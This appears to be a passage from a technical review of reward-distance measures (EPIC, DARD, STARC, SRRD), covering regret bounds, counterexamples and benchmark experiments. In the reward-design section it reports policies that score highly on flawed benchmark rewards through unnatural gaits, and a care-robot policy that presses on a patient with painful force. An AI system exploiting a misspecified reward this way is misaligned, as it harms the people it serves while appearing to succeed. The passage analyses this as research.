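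The comparison data should therefore contain far more rare events than ordinary driving does. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks also often contain too few of the most dangerous situations, and recommends reporting the risk of collisions and near-misses. For DARD, a team could add staged or simulated collisions and compute a separate distance on them, so that thousands of uneventful transitions don't obscure a disagreement between the reward functions about collisions.

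### A learned model that made rewards look too similar

DARD-L, the version with a learned transition model, gave nearly the same distances as DARD in most of the tests. In Bouncing Balls with random data, its distances from the ground truth were 0.029 for the regression reward and 0.108 for the preference reward, against DARD's 0.028 and 0.110. The exception was Reacher with expert data, where DARD-L gave 0.143 instead of 0.184 for the regression reward and 0.210 instead of 0.251 for the preference reward. It still ranked the two rewards correctly but underestimated both distances.

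Wulfe and colleagues traced this to small errors near the target. The expert keeps the arm's tip close to the edge of the zone that earns the goal bonus, so a tiny error in the predicted position can add or remove the whole bonus. They examined the 200 transitions where the learned model changed the transformed rewards most, and found that it consistently placed the tip too far from the target. They had trained the model to minimise squared error, which gives little weight to errors in very small distances. Many of the predicted positions were therefore clearly outside the bonus zone, where the reward is easier to learn, and DARD-L sampled too few of the borderline cases on which the rewards disagreed most. The model had also been trained only on random-policy data, which probably contributed to the errors.

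Average prediction error would not have revealed this problem. A better test is to check whether the model's predictions for real transitions it hasn't seen fall on the correct side of the boundaries that matter to the reward, such as the edge of the bonus zone or contact with another car. The test has to include cases on both sides. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports an attempt to make a robot model less optimistic by labelling every replay in an altered set as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but it also gave lower values to real successes. On new examples, the gap between its values for successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the paper's own method. Similarly, a driving model that predicts collisions everywhere would pass a test containing only collisions, but it would be no more useful to DARD than one that never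 predicts them.

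## What a distance shows about a misspecified reward

A reward distance measures how much a learned reward disagrees with a reference reward. A large distance suggests that the learned reward is misspecified if the reference is right. But when the reference is wrong, a learned reward that copies its mistakes will have a distance near zero, and one that corrects them will have a larger distance. The distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which reward is wrong.

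Even the rewards that come with standard benchmarks can be wrong. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function, receives feedback on a policy trained with it, and revises it. In tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also scripted two policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both scored about as well. In a task where a care robot scratches a patient's itch, one high-scoring policy pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A learned reward at distance zero from these benchmark rewards would encourage the same behaviour.

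Often there is no trusted reference reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different methods or datasets and looking for clusters. A large cluster is more likely to be right, because several methods produced similar rewards. But methods that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, so agreement is stronger evidence when the data differ too.

In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe reward distances as particularly suitable when a dataset already contains ground-truth rewards, but warn that a single kind of evaluation is often not enough. Similarly, Wulfe and colleagues think the main risk of DARD is that designers will use it in place of other validation.

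### Whether a small distance means low regret

Suppose the reference is right. The next question is how much harm a reward at a small distance from it could do. The usual measure is regret, the return lost under the ground-truth reward by following a policy that another reward prefers. For EPIC, Gleave and colleagues proved that if each reward has its own optimal policy,

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

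D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the ground-truth reward. K is at least 1, and it is large if either optimal policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that the distribution lacks, the bound doesn't apply.

The bound guarantees that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it is very loose. Suppose every reward is either 1 or −1 and γ is 0.95. Returns then lie between −20 and 20, so regret can't exceed 40 for any policy. Even with K at 1, the bound is at least 320 times the distance, so it can't improve on that limit of 40 unless the distance is below 0.125. With a uniform coverage distribution over 32 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 4,096, in which case the distance would have to be below about 0.00003.

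*STARC* extends the bound to any pair of policies, which is useful because trained policies are rarely optimal. It also argues that the bound has the wrong scale. A loss of 1 is trivial if returns range from 0 to 1,000 but is the largest possible loss if they range from 0 to 1. The size of the reward function, ‖R‖₂, doesn't distinguish these cases, because a reward can contain large values that hardly affect which policy does best.

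*STARC* therefore proposes two tests for a distance d, both of which measure regret against the full range of returns. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under rewards R₁ and R₂. The distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

If a distance is sound, a small value is sufficient for low regret; an unsound distance can be small even when regret is high. The distance is complete if a small value is also necessary for low regret. Formally, there must be a positive constant L such that, for any R₁ and R₂, two such policies exist for which the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). Without completeness, the distance can be large even when regret is low.

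A distance that ignores the dynamics can't be complete in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If the rewards depend only on the states, all policies have the same expected return, so regret is always zero however much the rewards differ. DARD uses the dynamics, so unlike EPIC it could in principle have been complete in such an environment.

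### A coin that fools both distances

Wulfe and colleagues published DARD without a regret bound, and *STARC* leaves open whether DARD has one. A small example shows that DARD isn't sound, at least where chance affects the next state. At each step, an agent chooses up or down. A fair coin then lands heads or tails, independently of the choice, and the next state records the result. The table gives three possible rewards.

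| Reward | Up, heads | Up, tails | Down, heads | Down, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | −99 | 99 | −101 |
| B | 99 | −101 | 101 | −99 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The best policy under A always chooses up, while the best policy under B always chooses down and is therefore the worst possible policy under A. But the coin accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.9998. Their distance is 0.01 under both EPIC and DARD, smaller than the distance of the successful regression reward in any of Wulfe and colleagues' tests. Raising the coin's payoff from 100 to 1,000 would reduce the distance to 0.001 without changing the regret, so no constant U can work.

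Rewards A and C show the opposite error. The coin's payoff averages zero whatever the agent does, so A and C rank all policies identically. Yet their distance is 0.70, close to the distance between unrelated rewards. Moving reward among an action's possible next states never changes the ranking of policies if the average stays the same. One of the objections to DARD in *STARC* is that DARD doesn't remove such changes.

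One fix would be to average each transformed reward over the model's predicted next states before computing the correlation. The distance would then be 1 between A and B and 0 between A and C. In Reacher, each action has only one possible next state, so averaging would change nothing. It would matter more in traffic or healthcare, where the same action can turn out well or badly.

Whether A and C should count as equivalent depends on what might change after deployment. If the agent later found a way to weight the coin, A would make it do so and C wouldn't. Averaging over next states would hide this difference, so a distance that averages this way relies even more on the dynamics staying the same.

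### Impossible transitions and the three-state cycle

Another objection is that DARD's transformation does more than shape the reward. EPIC's correction terms amount to shaping the reward with a particular potential and adding a constant, so the canonical reward has the same optimal policies as the original. DARD's first two corrections also amount to shaping, but its last term, which pairs successors of s with successors of s', depends jointly on s and s' in a way that a shaping term can't. *STARC* points out that it is therefore unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies as the original does, or whether two rewards that transform to the same values must be equivalent. Applying the transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

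These are gaps in the theory more than demonstrated failures. Users never train a policy on the transformed reward, so it doesn't have to rank policies correctly. But the distance is useful only if two rewards with similar transformed values lead to similar behaviour, and nobody has proved that they do.

The last term also lets impossible transitions affect the distance. To prove that DARD isn't complete, *STARC* uses an environment with three states, in which every action leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Two rewards are both zero on these transitions. On all impossible transitions, the first reward is 1 for action a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the second is 0 for a₁ and 1 for a₂. Every policy has a return of zero under both, so the rewards are equivalent in this environment.

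DARD can be calculated by hand here. With γ at 0.9 and both actions equally likely, both transformed rewards are zero on all possible transitions. On impossible ones, the first is 0.55 for a₁ and −0.45 for a₂, and the second is −0.45 for a₁ and 0.55 for a₂. Over all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, the correlation between the transformed rewards is −0.993, which gives a distance of 0.998, almost the maximum.

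This result depends on comparing the rewards over every pair of states, as *STARC*'s definition of DARD does. Wulfe and colleagues compare them on observed transitions, which in this environment are only the three steps of the cycle. Both lists of values would then be all zeros, so the correlation would be undefined. The example therefore doesn't show that DARD, as its designers use it, gives a false alarm.

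DARD can give a nonzero distance between two rewards that agree on every step the agent can take. The faulty jump from cell 0 to cell 3 in the earlier line example shows this when the same three moves are used on the ring of 12 cells, with γ at 0.5. Suppose the true reward is 1 for entering cell 6 and 0 otherwise, and a learned reward matches it except on the impossible jump from 0 to 3, where its output is 9 too high. If all 36 possible steps count equally, the DARD distance is 0.17, because the error changes the transformed value of the possible step from cell 1 to cell 2. The EPIC distance is 0.31. DARD is therefore incomplete under its own definition too, but this false alarm is much smaller than the one in the three-state cycle.

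### A distance based on values

*STARC* also describes a family of distances that it proves to be both sound and complete when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The version it tests most closely transforms a reward into

E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s)],

where S' is a real next state and V(s) is the return that some fixed policy, such as one acting at random, would expect from state s under the reward R. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping cancels. The average over S' deals with the coin. The method then scales each transformed reward to length 1 and measures how far apart the two are. It puts coin rewards A and C at distance zero, and A and B as far apart as possible. It also queries the reward only on transitions that can happen, so in principle it shares DARD's main advantage over EPIC.

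*STARC* tested how well reward distances correlate with the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions each. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the distance based on values. Measuring length and distance by absolute differences instead of squared ones raised the value-based distance's correlation to 0.873. The value-based transformation did better than EPIC's in 40 of the 42 ways of scaling and comparing the rewards.

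This is good evidence for the value-based distance when the rewards are exact, but a poor test of DARD. Like the 128 random rewards in Reacher, these rewards weren't learned, so they didn't test DARD's main advantage. The 0.782 also comes from a comparison over all pairs of states, including impossible transitions. How the comparison weights transitions seems to matter, because in the same experiment a value-based version that didn't average over next states could match the full one only when likely transitions got more weight.

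The main drawback is having to estimate V. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. The objection is fair about computation but less so about safety, because estimating the value of a fixed, known policy doesn't require letting a new one act. Each reward also needs its own estimate of V, whereas DARD can reuse its model's predictions for any number of rewards.

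Errors in the estimate can be large. In Reacher, *STARC* compared the ground truth with four other rewards, and got these distances on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Reward compared with the ground truth | Estimated distance | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ground truth plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | small |
| Random | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Ground truth with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

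The estimates put the rewards in the right order, so they could still rank candidates. But the estimated distance from the ground truth to the shaped reward, which is equivalent to it, is nearly two-thirds of the distance to an unrelated reward. The paper suggests this is because the calculation sums absolute values, so noise always increases the result. Shaping terms cancel exactly in DARD, so it seems safer than the value-based distance for checking a reward against a fixed threshold, until someone finds a less noisy way to estimate that distance.

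### Rewards known only from samples

Nyanhongo and colleagues designed SRRD, an eight-term distance, for rewards known only from sparse recordings. They prove a regret bound for it and compare how much shaping SRRD, DARD and EPIC could each leave behind when transitions are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, their upper bounds on the "relative shaping error" are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC.

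SRRD's advantage over DARD here is smaller than it seems. The relative error is the leftover shaping divided by the product of Z and the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. Multiplying each method's relative error bound by that product gives the same limit on the leftover shaping, 8M/3. SRRD therefore has an advantage under the theorem only if its transformed rewards are larger than DARD's, which is possible with more terms but not guaranteed.

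The experiments are more convincing. Nyanhongo and colleagues recorded several agents in each of seven settings, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. They obtained rewards for each agent's behaviour, inferring some from the recordings, and tried to identify which agent a reward came from by finding the nearest labelled rewards. They tested four kinds of reward per setting, and SRRD was significantly more accurate than DARD in 24 of the 28 comparisons. For one kind of inferred reward in a drone-combat game, SRRD identified the right agent 78.3% of the time and DARD 65.1%. The gap was often smaller, and DARD was slightly ahead in three comparisons.

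DARD was more accurate than EPIC in 12 of the 28 comparisons in this test and less accurate in 16. That is a poor result for DARD, but it couldn't use a transition model because it had only recorded values to look up. Identifying an agent is also a different task from predicting how well a policy will perform. SRRD is the better choice for fixed samples of rewards, but the experiment doesn't show that it is better for a reward network that can be queried freely.

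### When closeness did not predict success

*A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recently tested whether closeness to a reference matters in practice. It measured the EPIC distance between rewards written by language models and the reference rewards for 14 simulated tasks. Ten were robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and four were tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, such as hopping and swimming. The test covered four reward-writing systems over five rounds of revision, with ten repetitions.

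The rewards were much closer to the references than random rewards were. On Meta-World, their average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But revising the rewards didn't generally bring them closer. Of the 40 combinations of system and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly in 1 and rose significantly in 10. The distance also didn't predict which rewards produced successful policies. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

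Several features of the experiment could have weakened the relationship. It included only the best reward from each round, which left out the clear failures that are easiest to detect. The transitions came from a competent policy, so the distance depends little on how the rewards score mistakes. The Meta-World score is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task, while the reference reward also gives credit for reaching and grasping. A policy can complete the task without earning the most reference reward, so the result doesn't contradict EPIC's regret bound. It does mean that, among fairly good rewards, the one with the smallest distance may not train the best policy.

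The study tested EPIC rather than DARD. DARD might have done better, but these rewards were Python programs, so its advantage with neural networks would probably have made little difference. Differences in how easy the rewards were to learn from probably affected the scores too.

### Training a reward to be close

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) uses EPIC to train a reward rather than test one. Its network takes video of a robot as input and outputs a reward. People or simple programs label each moment of the demonstrations with the number of the current subtask, such as picking up a table leg or screwing it in. Training then reduces the EPIC distance between the network's output and these numbers. Because this reward depends only on the state the robot has reached, EPIC's correction is the same constant everywhere, so the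 network does not need to score impossible transitions.

On new recordings of a real furniture-assembly task, the network's distance from the subtask labels was 0.07, while the distances for three other learned rewards were 0.60 to 0.70. After 150 practice episodes, a robot trained with the network's reward completed an average of 2.45 subtasks, up from 1.10. Robots trained with two competing rewards reached 1.25 and 1.10. Replacing the EPIC objective with ordinary regression on the labels produced worse policies in simulated tasks.

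Kim and colleagues didn't aim for a distance of zero, because the label stays the same throughout a subtask and a perfect copy of it would give the robot no guidance until the subtask was complete. They found that minimising the distance alone could also overfit, and they added an objective that makes the reward rise as an expert demonstration progresses. A low distance on the training data isn't independent evidence that the reward is right when the reward was trained to minimise that distance, so they measured it on recordings the network hadn't seen.

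The simulated tasks also include a case where a large distance was a false alarm. A robot arm had to push an object to a target, and the learned reward was at a distance of 0.54 from the benchmark's hand-written reward, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.42. Agents trained on the learned reward still did better at the task than agents trained on the hand-written one.
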